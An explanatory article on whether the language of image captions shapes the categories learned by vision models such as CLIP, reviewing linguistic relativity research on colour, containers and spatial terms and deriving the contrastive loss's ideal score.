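# Does the language of image captions shape the categories of vision models?

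## What is the claim, and how do captions train a vision model?

Vision models are computer programs that sort images, match them to text or describe them. Many learned from photographs and their captions, most of which were in English. Languages differ in how they divide the visible world into categories, so a model that learns from captions might pick up one language's categories along with its words, and group images by those categories.

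Colour is a simple example. English speakers can use "blue" for both a summer sky and a naval uniform. Russian speakers call lighter blues *goluboy* and darker ones *siniy*, and they have no single word for the whole range, as Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) note in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*. Russian children learn both words early, and neither is specialist vocabulary like "cobalt" in English. Linguists often decide whether a colour term is basic using four criteria, which Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 and *Florence “blues” are clothed in triple basic terms* restates: the term is a single word, its meaning does not fall under another basic term, it applies to more than a narrow class of objects, and it is psychologically salient for all speakers. "Light blue" fails the first two, but *goluboy* and *siniy* share many properties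 with other basic colour words.

Suppose engineers train two copies of one model on the same photographs, the first with English captions and the second with Russian ones. The English captions use "blue" for both skies and uniforms, while the Russian captions use *goluboy* for the light blue skies and *siniy* for the dark blue uniforms. The second copy might treat the two shades as more different than the first does. Or both copies might distinguish the shades equally well, since the pixels differ, and only attach different words to them. English captions might also contain "navy" and "sky blue" often enough for the first copy to learn the same distinction.

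A lexical category is the set of things that one word of a language covers, such as everything English speakers call "blue". A category boundary is the place where speakers, or a model, stop using one word or group and start using another. Winawer and colleagues located the boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy* by showing each participant 20 blues, from light to dark, and noting where the answers switched from the first word to the second. Boundaries also vary in domains other than colour. Speakers of some languages locate objects by left and right and speakers of others by north and south, as Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, and Korean speakers must choose between a word for fitting tightly in something and a word for fitting loosely. A conceptual carving is a whole system of boundaries over a domain such as colour or space.

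### Linguistic relativity, strong and weak

The idea about models comes from linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that the language people speak influences how they think or perceive. It is often named after the linguist Edward Sapir and his student Benjamin Lee Whorf, although neither formally stated a single hypothesis, according to *Whorfian hypothesis*, an overview from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics.

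The strong version of the claim, also called linguistic determinism, is that language determines thought. The weak version is that language influences thought without determining it. *On the influence of thought on language* reports that researchers now generally reject the arguments for determinism. The weak version easily becomes a truism. Nobody doubts that language affects thought in some way, if only because people learn a great deal from reading and conversation.

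The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* gives a two-part template for claims that language affects thought. The linguistic part identifies a feature that is obligatory in one language and optional in another. The psychological part identifies an effect on thinking or perceiving that goes with speaking the first language. Either part can be false while the other is true, so a claim in this form can be shown to be wrong.

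When Winawer and colleagues asked English speakers to split the 20 blues into light and dark, the English speakers drew the line almost exactly where the Russian speakers did. English speakers can see the difference and can mark it when they want to, but Russian speakers are obliged to mark it whenever they name a blue thing in the ordinary way. Psychologists have tested whether that habit alters how fast Russian speakers tell blues apart.

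For vision models, the strong version would mean that a model trained only on English captions loses the difference between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue) altogether, so that no later training on top of it could recover the difference. That seems unlikely, given how much light and dark blue differ as raw pixels. The weak version would mean that both models keep the shades distinct, but the one trained on Russian captions sets them further apart at the point where Russian speakers switch from one word to the other.

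### From label lists to captions

For years, researchers usually trained vision models on large sets of photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. The best-known collection, ImageNet, gave models 1,000 categories to learn. Radford, Kim and colleagues argued in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that any such list limits a model, because each new concept requires new labels. They instead collected 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it, and used them to train a model called CLIP. The name now also covers the many models built the same way. Captions have since replaced label lists as the usual training signal, and Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues described CLIP's kind of training in *SigLIP 2* (2025) as the "mainstream approach" to the high-level understanding of images.

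Training on captions also changes who decides the categories. The designers of a label list decide in advance what counts as one kind of thing. With captions, that decision passes to the people who write them, and their language partly determines how they make it.

CLIP consists of two networks, a vision encoder and a text encoder. The vision encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the common design, which Vo explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the encoder cuts the image into small squares, turns each square into numbers, and then revises each square's numbers based on all the other squares. An embedding is like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Images with similar embeddings lie close together, and the model treats them as alike. The text encoder turns a caption or phrase into an embedding on the same map.

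Before training, the positions mean nothing. Contrastive training gives them meaning through a matching task. CLIP received 32,768 images at a time, along with their captions, and was trained to match each image to its caption. The training procedure repeatedly adjusted both encoders so that every image moved a little closer to its own caption and a little further from the others. The model could learn what a dog is only from which images came with texts containing "dog". How strongly shared wording draws two images together depends on the details of the training loss, the measure of error that these adjustments reduce.

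Once trained, CLIP can label images the same way. A user writes candidate phrases, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's.

English vocabulary helped to determine which photographs the model was trained on, as well as what the captions said about them. Radford and colleagues gathered their pairs by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 terms. The list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and they added pairs of words that occur together much more often than chance would predict, the titles of popular articles and the entries of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Later encoders use captions in more languages but still rely mostly on English. SigLIP 2, a family of encoders from Google DeepMind, draws on a collection in 109 languages, and 90% of its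 training pairs come from English web pages. Its training also includes tasks that involve no text, such as inferring the hidden parts of an image, so captions are not the only influence on how a recent encoder groups pictures.

### How a model comes to answer in words

CLIP can match pictures to sentences, but it cannot write sentences. The chatbots that answer questions about photographs are generative vision-language models. Engineers build most of these by fitting a connector between a vision encoder already trained on images and a language model already trained on text, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026).

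The connector in LLaVA, an influential early example from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is just a single layer between CLIP's vision encoder and a language model named Vicuna. This layer converts the encoder's output into the format in which Vicuna receives words. Vicuna then receives a picture as a series of word-like items alongside the question, and produces its answer one word at a time.

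Any such answer depends on two models trained on different data. The encoder learned from captioned pictures, while the language model learned from a far larger body of text, most of which had no pictures. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, observe that LLaVA can write captions in several languages even though its training data were in English, because its language model had already learned those languages. If LLaVA calls a sky *goluboy*, the word comes from the language model, and CLIP's encoder may have learned nothing from Russian.

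Some recent models depart from the standard design. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 trains its vision encoder from scratch together with the language model. Google's Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling have no separate encoder and take in patches of pixels almost directly. But Harwath and colleagues found that the early layers of Gemma 4 12B and of a smaller Inkling model do much the same work as an encoder, so we can still ask how such models group images before words are involved. The captions are changing too. For the main stage of their experiments, Brown and colleagues used captions that another model had rewritten, so the wording reflects the rewriting model's habits of description as well as the human writer's.

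### Three places where language could act

The language of the captions could affect a vision model in three places. The first is how the encoder groups images, meaning which pictures it places close together when no words are involved. The second is the match between images and words, such as the range of shades that "blue" or *goluboy* fits best. The third is the words that a generative model outputs when someone asks it a question.

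Evidence for an effect in one of these places is not evidence for an effect in another. A CLIP model may assign *goluboy* to light blues and *siniy* to dark ones without a mistake, even though its image embeddings change quite evenly from light to dark, with no jump where the words change. The text encoder only has to put the two words near opposite ends of the range to create a boundary between them. Conversely, an image encoder might separate light from dark blue sharply while the English word "blue" sits between the two groups and fits both.

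A generative model's output is less direct evidence of how the model sees. A language model can write that a sky is *goluboy* because Russian texts often do, whatever the pixels show. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) shows that a model training on images with text can get better at predicting the text without using the image. To check for this, Ge, Li and Qiu replace the image with a plain grey one and measure how much worse the predictions become. A study of colour words would need a similar check before treating a model's answers as evidence of how the model sees.

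Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, stress that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. If the encoder discards the difference between two shades, the language model can't recover it from the image, but even if the encoder keeps the difference, the language model may not use it.

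Research on people includes a similar distinction. The psychologist Dan Slobin proposed that a language steers its speakers' attention while they prepare to speak or write in it, and that the effect fades soon afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this "thinking for speaking" as a competitor to the usual form of relativity, in which the effect persists even when people aren't preparing to say anything. A model that divides blues in the Russian way only when it writes Russian would resemble Slobin's speakers. The encoder is the better place to look for the more persistent effect. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) makes the related point that encoders are arguably better models of perception than systems optimised to generate text.

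### What captions mention and where words divide

A second confusion is between salience and boundaries in captions. Salience is how often speakers mention a thing that is visible in a picture. For a photograph of a woman in a dark blue coat on a bench beside a lake, writers in one language may usually mention the colour of the coat, while writers in another may usually mention the lake. Boundaries determine which blues share a word when a writer does mention the colour.

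Two languages can differ in their categories but not in what their writers tend to mention, or the reverse. If Russian writers seldom mentioned colour, a model would have few chances to learn the distinction between *goluboy* and *siniy*, even though Russian requires it. English writers who often added "navy" or "light blue" could teach a similar distinction, even though English doesn't require it. If captions leave out benches, training does little to make a model keep information about them in its embeddings. This can look like a missing category even if the language has a word for benches.

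A method that suits one of these subjects may be useless for the other. Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether captions in seven languages mention the same objects, attributes and relations, so they translated all of them into English before counting. That is sensible for a study of salience, since it makes the contents comparable. It would spoil a study of boundaries, because a *goluboy* coat and a *siniy* coat can both be translated as "a blue coat".

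### A question that evidence can answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia's template applies to models with little change. For colour, the linguistic half is that someone naming the colour of a blue thing in a Russian caption has to choose between two words, while someone writing in English can use one word for both shades. The other half compares two models that differ only in the language of their captions, with the same photographs, design and amount of training. The photographs have to be the same because Russian and English websites show different things, so a difference between the models could otherwise come from the pictures. The encyclopedia similarly warns that differences between people may come from culture rather than language.

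A researcher could then show both models a series of blues in even steps from light to dark. The model trained on Russian captions might place two shades on opposite sides of the *goluboy*–*siniy* boundary further apart than two shades the same number of steps apart on one side. People similarly find it easier to tell things apart across a category boundary, an effect called categorical perception. If this difference appears with Russian captions and is smaller or absent with English ones, the caption language has shaped the encoder's categories. If both models space the shades alike, it has not, even if they name the shades differently.

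A third model, trained on images without captions, would show whether Russian captions had added a division or English captions had weakened one that was already there. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* makes a similar comparison on a small scale, between a network with Russian colour labels and a purely perceptual one. Separate tests are needed for how a model matches images to words and for which words a generative model produces. For the encoder, the general question is whether changing only the language of the captions shifts the model's grouping of images towards the word boundaries of the new language.

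## Do people who speak different languages see different categories?

Languages differ greatly in how their words divide colours, objects and positions in space, but whether their speakers perceive these things differently is much less certain. Some colour experiments have found an effect, but it tends to be small and to depend on the task. Other laboratories have failed to replicate some of the best-known results. People who name household containers very differently still largely agree on which ones are alike.

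### Where colour words divide

Researchers usually compare colour words using a set of 330 coloured chips, of which 320 combine 40 hues with eight levels of lightness and ten run from white through grey to black. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay used almost the same set for *Basic Color Terms* (1969), in which speakers of 20 languages marked the range of each basic colour word and chose its best example. They concluded that languages have between two and eleven basic colour categories and acquire them in a partly fixed order, though they allowed that Russian might have a twelfth. In the World Color Survey, a later project by Kay, Berlin and others, fieldworkers showed the chips one at a time to about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages.

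The best examples of colour categories vary less between languages than the boundaries do. According to research reviewed in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues, 2026), the best examples cluster near the same white, black, red, green, yellow and blue across more than 110 languages. The paper's own experiment shows how gradually a colour word can stop applying. The researchers asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 shades of red, yellow and green in Kazakh, Russian or English, using any words they liked. About 66% of the answers for the green shades were words for green, compared with 46% for red and 39% for yellow. Many people wrote words such as "coral", "mustard" or "lettuce" instead. People gave vivid shades the expected name 74% of the time and washed-out shades 25% of the time.

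The experiment can't show whether the three languages divide colours differently. About 71% of the answers were in Russian and only 6% in Kazakh, and Toganas and colleagues mapped all of them onto one shared list of categories before counting. They also left out blue, where Russian and English differ most clearly.

### Judging and remembering colours

In *What Is the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (1984), Kay and Willett Kempton tested whether a boundary between colour words changes which colours look alike. They compared English speakers with speakers of Tarahumara, a language of northern Mexico that has one basic word for both green and blue. Each person saw three chips from the green–blue range and chose the one most different from the other two. English speakers exaggerated the differences across the boundary between "green" and "blue" in 29 of 30 cases. Tarahumara speakers did so in 13 of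 24, about what chance would give. The study tested only five English speakers and four Tarahumara speakers.

Kay and Kempton suspected that the English speakers were using the colour names to settle a hard choice. In a second experiment, they showed English speakers only two of the three chips at a time. The experimenter described the middle chip, which was always in view, as greener than one neighbour and bluer than the other. Because people had now accepted both words for the same chip, they could no longer use its name to choose, and the exaggeration disappeared. The English speakers had seen the colours without the distortion all along, or at least could do so when the names were no help.

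Memory tasks give a similar result. The experimenter shows a colour, removes it, and then asks the person to pick it out from two. English speakers do better when the two colours fall on opposite sides of the boundary between "green" and "blue". Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better across Berinmo boundaries but not across English ones, as *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* (2016) recounts. A person who half remembers a shade, but clearly remembers that it was "green", can use the word to fill in the rest, so the result need not mean that the colours look different.

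### The Russian blues

Winawer and colleagues designed their experiment on *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue) to avoid both problems. Each person saw three blue squares and pressed a key to show which of the bottom two was identical to the top one. The question had a correct answer and the squares stayed in view, so nobody had to guess what the experimenter meant by "similar" or remember a colour. The researchers measured how quickly people answered. In the harder trials, the wrong square was two steps away from the right one in a series of 20 blues, and in the easier trials, four steps away.

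People did the task in three conditions: with no second task, while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and while remembering a pattern of black squares in a grid. Rehearsing digits occupies the mental resources people use for words, while remembering the grid is about as difficult but doesn't involve words. If Russian speakers were relying on the colour names, only the digits should interfere. The table shows average response times in milliseconds on the harder trials for 21 speakers of each language.

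| Second task | Russian speakers, across the boundary | Russian speakers, within a category | English speakers, across the boundary | English speakers, within a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remembering a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Without a second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two shades had different Russian names than when they shared one. They kept this advantage while remembering a grid pattern but lost it while remembering digits. English speakers showed no reliable advantage in any condition, and neither group showed one in the easier trials.

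Winawer and colleagues concluded that language affects the decision while a person is making it. If years of speaking Russian had permanently sharpened the visual system at this boundary, remembering a few digits should not have removed the benefit.

The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The whole pattern, in which the advantage depends on both the second task and the difficulty, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Without a second task, Russian speakers were also less accurate across the boundary (87%) than within a category (93%). They may have answered faster across the boundary only because they were less careful, although further analyses by Winawer and colleagues counted against this.

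Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the colour task without the second tasks and did not find the advantage. Their first experiment compared 17 Russian speakers with 18 controls in Aberdeen. It used 15 of the original 20 colours and showed each pair 40 times instead of four. The Russian speakers were slower overall than the controls, and they were no faster across their boundary than within a category. In a second experiment, with 20 Russian speakers in Moscow, estimated response times across the boundary and within a category differed by about one millisecond.

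Martinovic and colleagues suggest that the original result came from the brightness of the colours. In their first experiment, people took longer to tell dark blues apart than light ones. Dark pairs would have raised the average time within a category, and such differences tend to be larger in people who respond slowly, as the Russian speakers in the original study did. This could produce an apparent advantage at the boundary even if language had no effect. Brightness doesn't easily explain why the digits removed the advantage and the grid did not, because the same dark pairs appeared in all three conditions. Martinovic and colleagues did not repeat that part of the original experiment.

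Their replication has its own weaknesses. Most of the Russian speakers in Aberdeen had also grown up with a Baltic language, and only 11 of the 18 controls spoke English as their first language. The Moscow experiment also tested the boundary between *goluboy* and green as a comparison, because that boundary is far less disputed. The average advantage there also reflected slower responses to the bluer pairs. If the method does not clearly show an effect at that boundary, it may also miss a small one between the two blues.

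In Aberdeen, Russian speakers switched from *siniy* to *goluboy* more abruptly than the controls switched from "dark blue" to "light blue", even though the experiment found no effect of the Russian boundary on speed. Moving from 50% to 75% agreement on a name took about 1.3 steps of the colour series for the Russian speakers and 2.0 for the controls. In Moscow, showing people more light or more dark blues shifted the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy*, but showing them more blues or more greens did not shift the boundary between *goluboy* and green.

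### An effect that comes and goes

Supporters of relativity often reply that the effect depends on the task and on which language a person is using. *Active language modulates color perception in bilinguals* (2024) tests this with people who speak Lithuanian, which has two words for blue, and Norwegian, which has one. They showed an advantage across the Lithuanian boundary when they did a verbal task in Lithuanian, but not in Norwegian. Comparing the same people in two languages rules out many cultural explanations. The result also complicates the Russian experiment, because here a verbal task in Lithuanian did not remove the effect. Winawer and colleagues gave all their instructions in English, so their Russian speakers may have rehearsed the digits in English too.

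*Lexical color categories in balanced proficient bilinguals* (Simoncelli and Kihlstedt, 2025) adapted the Russian design for 66 speakers of French, Italian or both. Italian speakers distinguish *blu* (dark blue) from *azzurro* (light blue), while French speakers use *bleu* for both. French speakers were roughly 100 milliseconds faster with dark blues than with light ones, while Italian speakers were about 20 milliseconds faster with light ones. This is weak evidence for categorical perception, because the analysis compares dark pairs with light pairs and doesn't test whether people are faster when the two colours fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Differences in brightness could again have contributed to the results.

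Not every boundary between colour words has an effect. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) reports no rise in sensitivity at the boundary between purple and pink, whatever the size of the colour difference. Its title also contradicts the findings of Winawer and colleagues, whose Russian speakers showed an advantage only when the colours were close together. The vision scientists Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner have proposed that people pay more attention to differences that their words mark. That would help explain why results vary with the task and practice, a pattern that *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (2026) also describes. It would also mean that language affects people's attention more than how colours look to them.

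### Containers: different names, similar sorting

Colour is an unusual domain because shades vary continuously. Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues studied ordinary objects in *Knowing versus Naming* (1999). They showed pictures of 60 common containers, such as bottles, jars and boxes, to speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. Some people named each object, while others sorted the objects into piles by physical, functional or overall similarity.

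English, Spanish and Chinese speakers named the containers very differently. Spanish speakers divided the 16 objects that English speakers called "bottle" among seven categories. Chinese speakers put 40 of the 60 objects into a single category, which included everything English speakers called "jar" and most of what they called "bottle". But when the three groups sorted the containers into piles, the piles were similar and agreed far more closely than the names did. If names directly reflected perceived similarity, the piles should have differed greatly too.

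An object may not share a name with the objects it most resembles, because names also depend on history. A manufacturer may call a new plastic container a "bottle" because it replaces a glass bottle, even if it looks more like a jar. Speakers learn such uses one by one, and the uses remain in the language, without anyone having to change their mind about which objects look alike.

The same gap could mislead anyone studying vision models. Asking a model to name a picture is like the naming task, while measuring the distances between its image embeddings is closer to the sorting task. A model could label an object *ping* (瓶) in Chinese and "jar" in English and still place its picture in the same position relative to other pictures, so researchers can't tell from the labels alone how its encoder groups images.

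Sorting also has limits. People who sort 60 objects into similar piles could still differ slightly on the few near a boundary, and this would barely affect the overall agreement between their piles. The colour experiments test for this kind of small, local difference.

### Fitting, facing and turning

English speakers put a cassette *in* its case and a cap *on* a pen. Korean speakers can use one verb, *kkita*, for both, because the parts fit together tightly. They use a different verb for putting an apple in a bowl, where the fit is loose. Soonja Choi and Melissa Bowerman described this difference in *Learning to Express Motion Events in English and Korean* (1991). Children learn these patterns early. In a later experiment by Choi, Bowerman and colleagues, toddlers aged 18 to 23 months heard a spatial word while watching two scenes side by side. Those learning English looked towards scenes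 of containment when they heard "in", and those learning Korean looked towards scenes of tight fit when they heard *kkita*.

Infants seem to notice tight fit before they know any word for it. In *Conceptual Precursors to Language* (2004), Susan Hespos and Elizabeth Spelke repeatedly showed five-month-olds from English-speaking homes either a tight fit or a loose one until they lost interest. The infants looked longer when the fit then changed from tight to loose or the reverse, so they could tell the two apart. When adults judged how similar such events were, Korean speakers took account of the difference, while English speakers paid little attention to it. This suggests that Korean doesn't create the distinction, and that learning English may lead people to neglect it. Captions could similarly lead an encoder to neglect a difference between two kinds of scene that it initially separated.

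Languages differ even more in how they describe directions. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, usually locate objects "uphill" (roughly south) or "downhill" (roughly north), where English speakers would use left and right. Penelope Brown, Stephen Levinson and their colleagues tested whether this habit extends to tasks without words. A person memorised a row of toy animals on a table, turned around to face a second table, and rebuilt the row. Dutch speakers tended to keep the animals facing the same way relative to their own bodies, so an animal that had faced left still faced left. Tzeltal speakers tended to keep the direction relative to the land, so an animal that had faced north still faced north.

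Either answer is correct, so the task is ambiguous, as Kay and Kempton's first experiment was. Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman argued in *Turning the Tables* (2002) that people choose whichever solution the surroundings suggest, and they changed American students' answers by adding landmarks. Levinson and colleagues replied that the students were orienting the row to the landmark, which is different from using compass-like directions. Later, Li and others gave Tzeltal speakers versions of the task with only one right answer. The speakers solved the problems that depended on left and right at least as well as those that depended on the land. Tzeltal speakers can therefore think in terms of left and right, and the two groups seem to differ in which solution they prefer when more than one is correct.

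Speakers of different languages can treat different sides of the same object as its front. When a ball lies between them and a tree, English speakers usually say the ball is "in front of" the tree, as if the tree were facing them. Hausa speakers in West Africa often treat the tree as facing the same way they are, so they say the ball is "behind" it. Both see the same scene and know which object is closer. A test of a vision model would have to distinguish a mistake about where the ball is from a different convention for describing it.

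### Do labels change perception or judgement?

In *Linguistically Modulated Perception and Cognition* (2012), the psychologist Gary Lupyan offers an explanation for why language effects can be widespread yet easy to remove. He distinguishes a lasting change from a temporary one. Practice with words might gradually alter how the brain represents colours, making shades with the same name more similar and shades with different names less similar. This change should remain while people rehearse digits. Alternatively, seeing a colour might activate its name, which might briefly feed back into visual processing and make the colour seem more typical of its category. Rehearsing digits would interrupt this feedback. Lupyan calls the second idea the label-feedback hypothesis.

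Gleitman draws the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. She argues that if keeping people busy with a verbal task removes the difference between speakers of two languages, their underlying perception must have been the same all along. Lupyan replies that this assumes verbal and non-verbal processes are strictly separate. If names come to mind quickly and automatically whenever people look at things, their influence is part of how people normally see, even if an experimenter can block it.

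Some of the evidence for feedback comes from experiments that vary the words people are given within one language. Hearing "blue" just before a trial makes people much better at telling blues from greens, as Lupyan, Abdel Rahman and colleagues report in *Effects of Language on Visual Perception* (2020). They also describe a black-and-white picture so degraded that only about 25% of people recognise the object in it. When people had 15 possible names to choose from, 89% picked the right one. Names may help the visual system organise the picture, but a list of options also makes it easier to reason out the answer.

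Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl make this kind of objection in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016). They argue that none of the hundreds of studies claiming that thought or language alters perception has ruled out more ordinary explanations. People may see the same thing but judge or remember it differently, guess what the experimenter wants, or direct their attention elsewhere. The pictures or colours may also differ in simple properties such as brightness. Several of these explanations fit the colour research well. People made a judgement in Kay and Kempton's first experiment and relied on memory in the Berinmo experiments, and Martinovic and colleagues suggested brightness as an explanation for the Russian blues results.

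Lupyan and colleagues answer that brain recordings show effects of language too early to come from later judgement. Electrodes on the scalp have picked up differences between speakers of different languages about a tenth of a second after a colour appears. *Language and Color Perception* (2019) recounts a well-known case in which a change between light and dark blue produced a larger brain response in Greek speakers, who have separate words for the two, than in English speakers.

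The evidence for that answer is now much weaker. In several experiments on these early responses, reported in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026) found that the responses reflect hue, saturation and brightness contrast, and the brain's adaptation to them, with no sign of colour categories. This removes some of the strongest evidence for an early influence of language, but doesn't rule out a later one. Winawer and Witthoft (2020), two of the researchers behind the original Russian experiment, also acknowledge that results have been mixed and that it is often unclear at what level of processing an effect arises.

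The distinction between lasting and temporary effects matters for CLIP because its vision encoder processes images without access to captions. Captions can therefore influence the encoder only through lasting changes during training, and the Russian experiment provided no evidence of such changes in people. But a network can learn in ways that people don't, and *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* reports greater separation between blues after training with Russian labels. So the human evidence neither establishes nor rules out an effect on encoders.

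### Why categories vary, but only within limits

Languages divide colours in only a small fraction of the possible ways. One explanation is that sets of colour words tend to support efficient communication, letting listeners work out what speakers mean without requiring people to learn too many distinctions. Without this limit on variation, captions in two languages might give models almost unrelated colour categories.

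Terry Regier, Charles Kemp and Kay set out a way to measure this in *Word Meanings across Languages Support Efficient Communication* (2015). Suppose a speaker has colour *i* in mind and names it. The listener uses the name to estimate which colour the speaker meant, and assigns the correct one a probability *l(i)*. The information lost is log₂(1/*l(i)*) bits. Multiplying this loss by how often people need to talk about each colour, *n(i)*, and adding up the results gives the average cost of the system:

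*E* = Σ *n(i)* log₂(1/*l(i)*)

If a language has one word for four equally common colours, a listener can only give each colour a probability of one quarter, and so lacks two bits of information about which one the speaker means. If it has two words that each cover two colours, the listener lacks one bit, and if it has four words, the listener lacks none. But each extra word makes the system more complex. Languages can be at different points on this trade-off, which is why one may have three basic colour words and another eleven.

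Efficiency also limits where the boundaries go. Listeners can guess more accurately which colour a speaker means when each word covers colours that look alike, so a word for yellow and dark blue but nothing in between would work poorly. Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal tested this by shifting all the boundaries of the colour systems in the World Color Survey around the circle of hues. Most of the real systems grouped similar colours together better than any of their shifted versions. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues later found that the languages in the survey came close to the theoretical limit on how much information a system of a given complexity can convey.

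Many different colour-naming systems can be nearly optimal, so efficiency narrows the options but doesn't determine which one a language uses. Efficiency also implies that captions in two languages will usually match for typical reds or greens and differ mainly for shades near the category boundaries. A test that shows a model only bright, typical colours could miss the effect of language altogether.

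Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, looked for shared structure on a much larger scale, comparing 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. They fed each word on its own into two multilingual text models and recorded its embedding. Using representational similarity analysis, they measured how far apart every pair of concepts was in each language and checked whether other languages ranked the pairs in the same order. A score of 0 means that two languages rank the pairs identically, and 1 means the rankings are unrelated.

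Agreement was slight but better than chance, with average scores of 0.910 in one model and 0.932 in the other (lower scores mean closer agreement). It was somewhat greater for "socio-cultural" words than for words about nature and motion, with scores of 0.874 and 0.924 in the first model. The socio-cultural group included words for colour, time, numbers and tools, so the comparison doesn't show how far colour vocabularies agree.

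These scores describe text models, not people. Some of the disagreement may come from the models themselves, which normally read words in sentences and had much more training text in some languages than in others. Malt's study of containers is also a reason for caution, because speakers of three languages agreed closely about how similar real objects were. Wang and colleagues predict that people's judgements will also agree more across languages for socio-cultural words than for words about nature and motion. Experiments with speakers could test this.

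## How could the words in captions change which images a model treats as alike?

Captions can influence CLIP's vision encoder only through the training loss. In theory, separating two images lowers this loss only if people would describe them differently. English speakers sometimes describe light and dark blue differently, but Russian speakers do so far more consistently. Treating the two shades as alike should therefore raise the loss more when the captions are in Russian.

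### The contrastive loss

Each training step uses a batch of *N* images, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and their captions, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. The embedding of an image *x* is *f*(*x*), and the embedding of a caption *t* is *g*(*t*). CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. Multiplying two embeddings number by number and adding up the results then gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The score of an image and a caption is

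*s*(*x*, *t*) = *f*(*x*) · *g*(*t*) / *τ*

The temperature, *τ*, is a positive number that training adjusts along with the encoders. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and kept it at or above 0.01, so scores stay between −100 and 100.

Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, write out the loss in full:

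*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ log( exp *s*(*x*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*x*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ) ) + log( exp *s*(*x*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*x*ⱼ, *t*ᵢ) ) ]

Here *i* picks out one true pair and *j* runs through all *N* candidates. The exponential makes each score positive, and dividing by the sum turns the scores into probabilities. The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for image *i*, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption *i*. If the model always gives the correct match a probability of 1, both logarithms and the loss are 0. If it gives each of CLIP's 32,768 candidates the same probability, the loss is about 10.4.

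Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a light blue coat and one of a dark blue coat, both captioned "a blue coat". The captions are identical, so they have the same embedding. No change to the encoders can make either photograph match its own caption better than the other one, so these two pairs don't train the model to tell the coats apart.

### The ideal score

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, worked out which scores make this kind of loss as small as possible. They wanted to predict later parts of a recording or picture from earlier ones, but *OODBench* (2026) applies the same reasoning to images and captions.

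Take one image *x* and a line-up of *N* captions. The right caption comes from the image's caption distribution, *p*(*t*|*x*), which is the probability that speakers of the language would give each possible caption to that image. The other captions belong to other images, so they come from *p*(*t*), the frequency of each caption in the whole collection. If caption *i* is the right one, the probability of this line-up is *p*(*t*ᵢ|*x*) multiplied by *p*(*t*ⱼ) for every other caption. Comparing the *N* possibilities by Bayes' rule, and dividing top and bottom by the product of all the *p*(*t*ⱼ), gives

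P(caption *i* is right) = *r*(*x*, *t*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *r*(*x*, *t*ⱼ), where *r*(*x*, *t*) = *p*(*t*|*x*) / *p*(*t*)

The model's own probability has the same form, with exp *s* in place of *r*. The loss is smallest when the two probabilities agree for every line-up, and this requires

*s*(*x*, *t*) = log[*p*(*t*|*x*) / *p*(*t*)] + *b*(*x*)

The extra term *b*(*x*) can be any number that depends only on the image, because raising all of an image's scores equally doesn't change which caption fits it best. The other half of the loss compares images for a single caption, and by the same argument it allows an extra term that depends only on the caption. Both halves can reach their minimum together only if the extra term depends on neither, which gives the result that Uesaka and colleagues use:

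*s*(*x*, *t*) = log[*p*(*t*|*x*) / *p*(*t*)] + constant

The ideal score therefore measures how much more likely a caption is for this image than for an image picked at random. A caption that is 100 times more likely for this image scores log 100, or about 4.6, plus the constant. The ideal score does not depend on the number of captions in the line-up.

The frequency *p*(*t*) does not depend on the image, so two images with the same caption distribution have the same ideal score against every caption, and separating them would not lower the loss. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the same tendency less formally: images that suit similar descriptions should end up with similar features.

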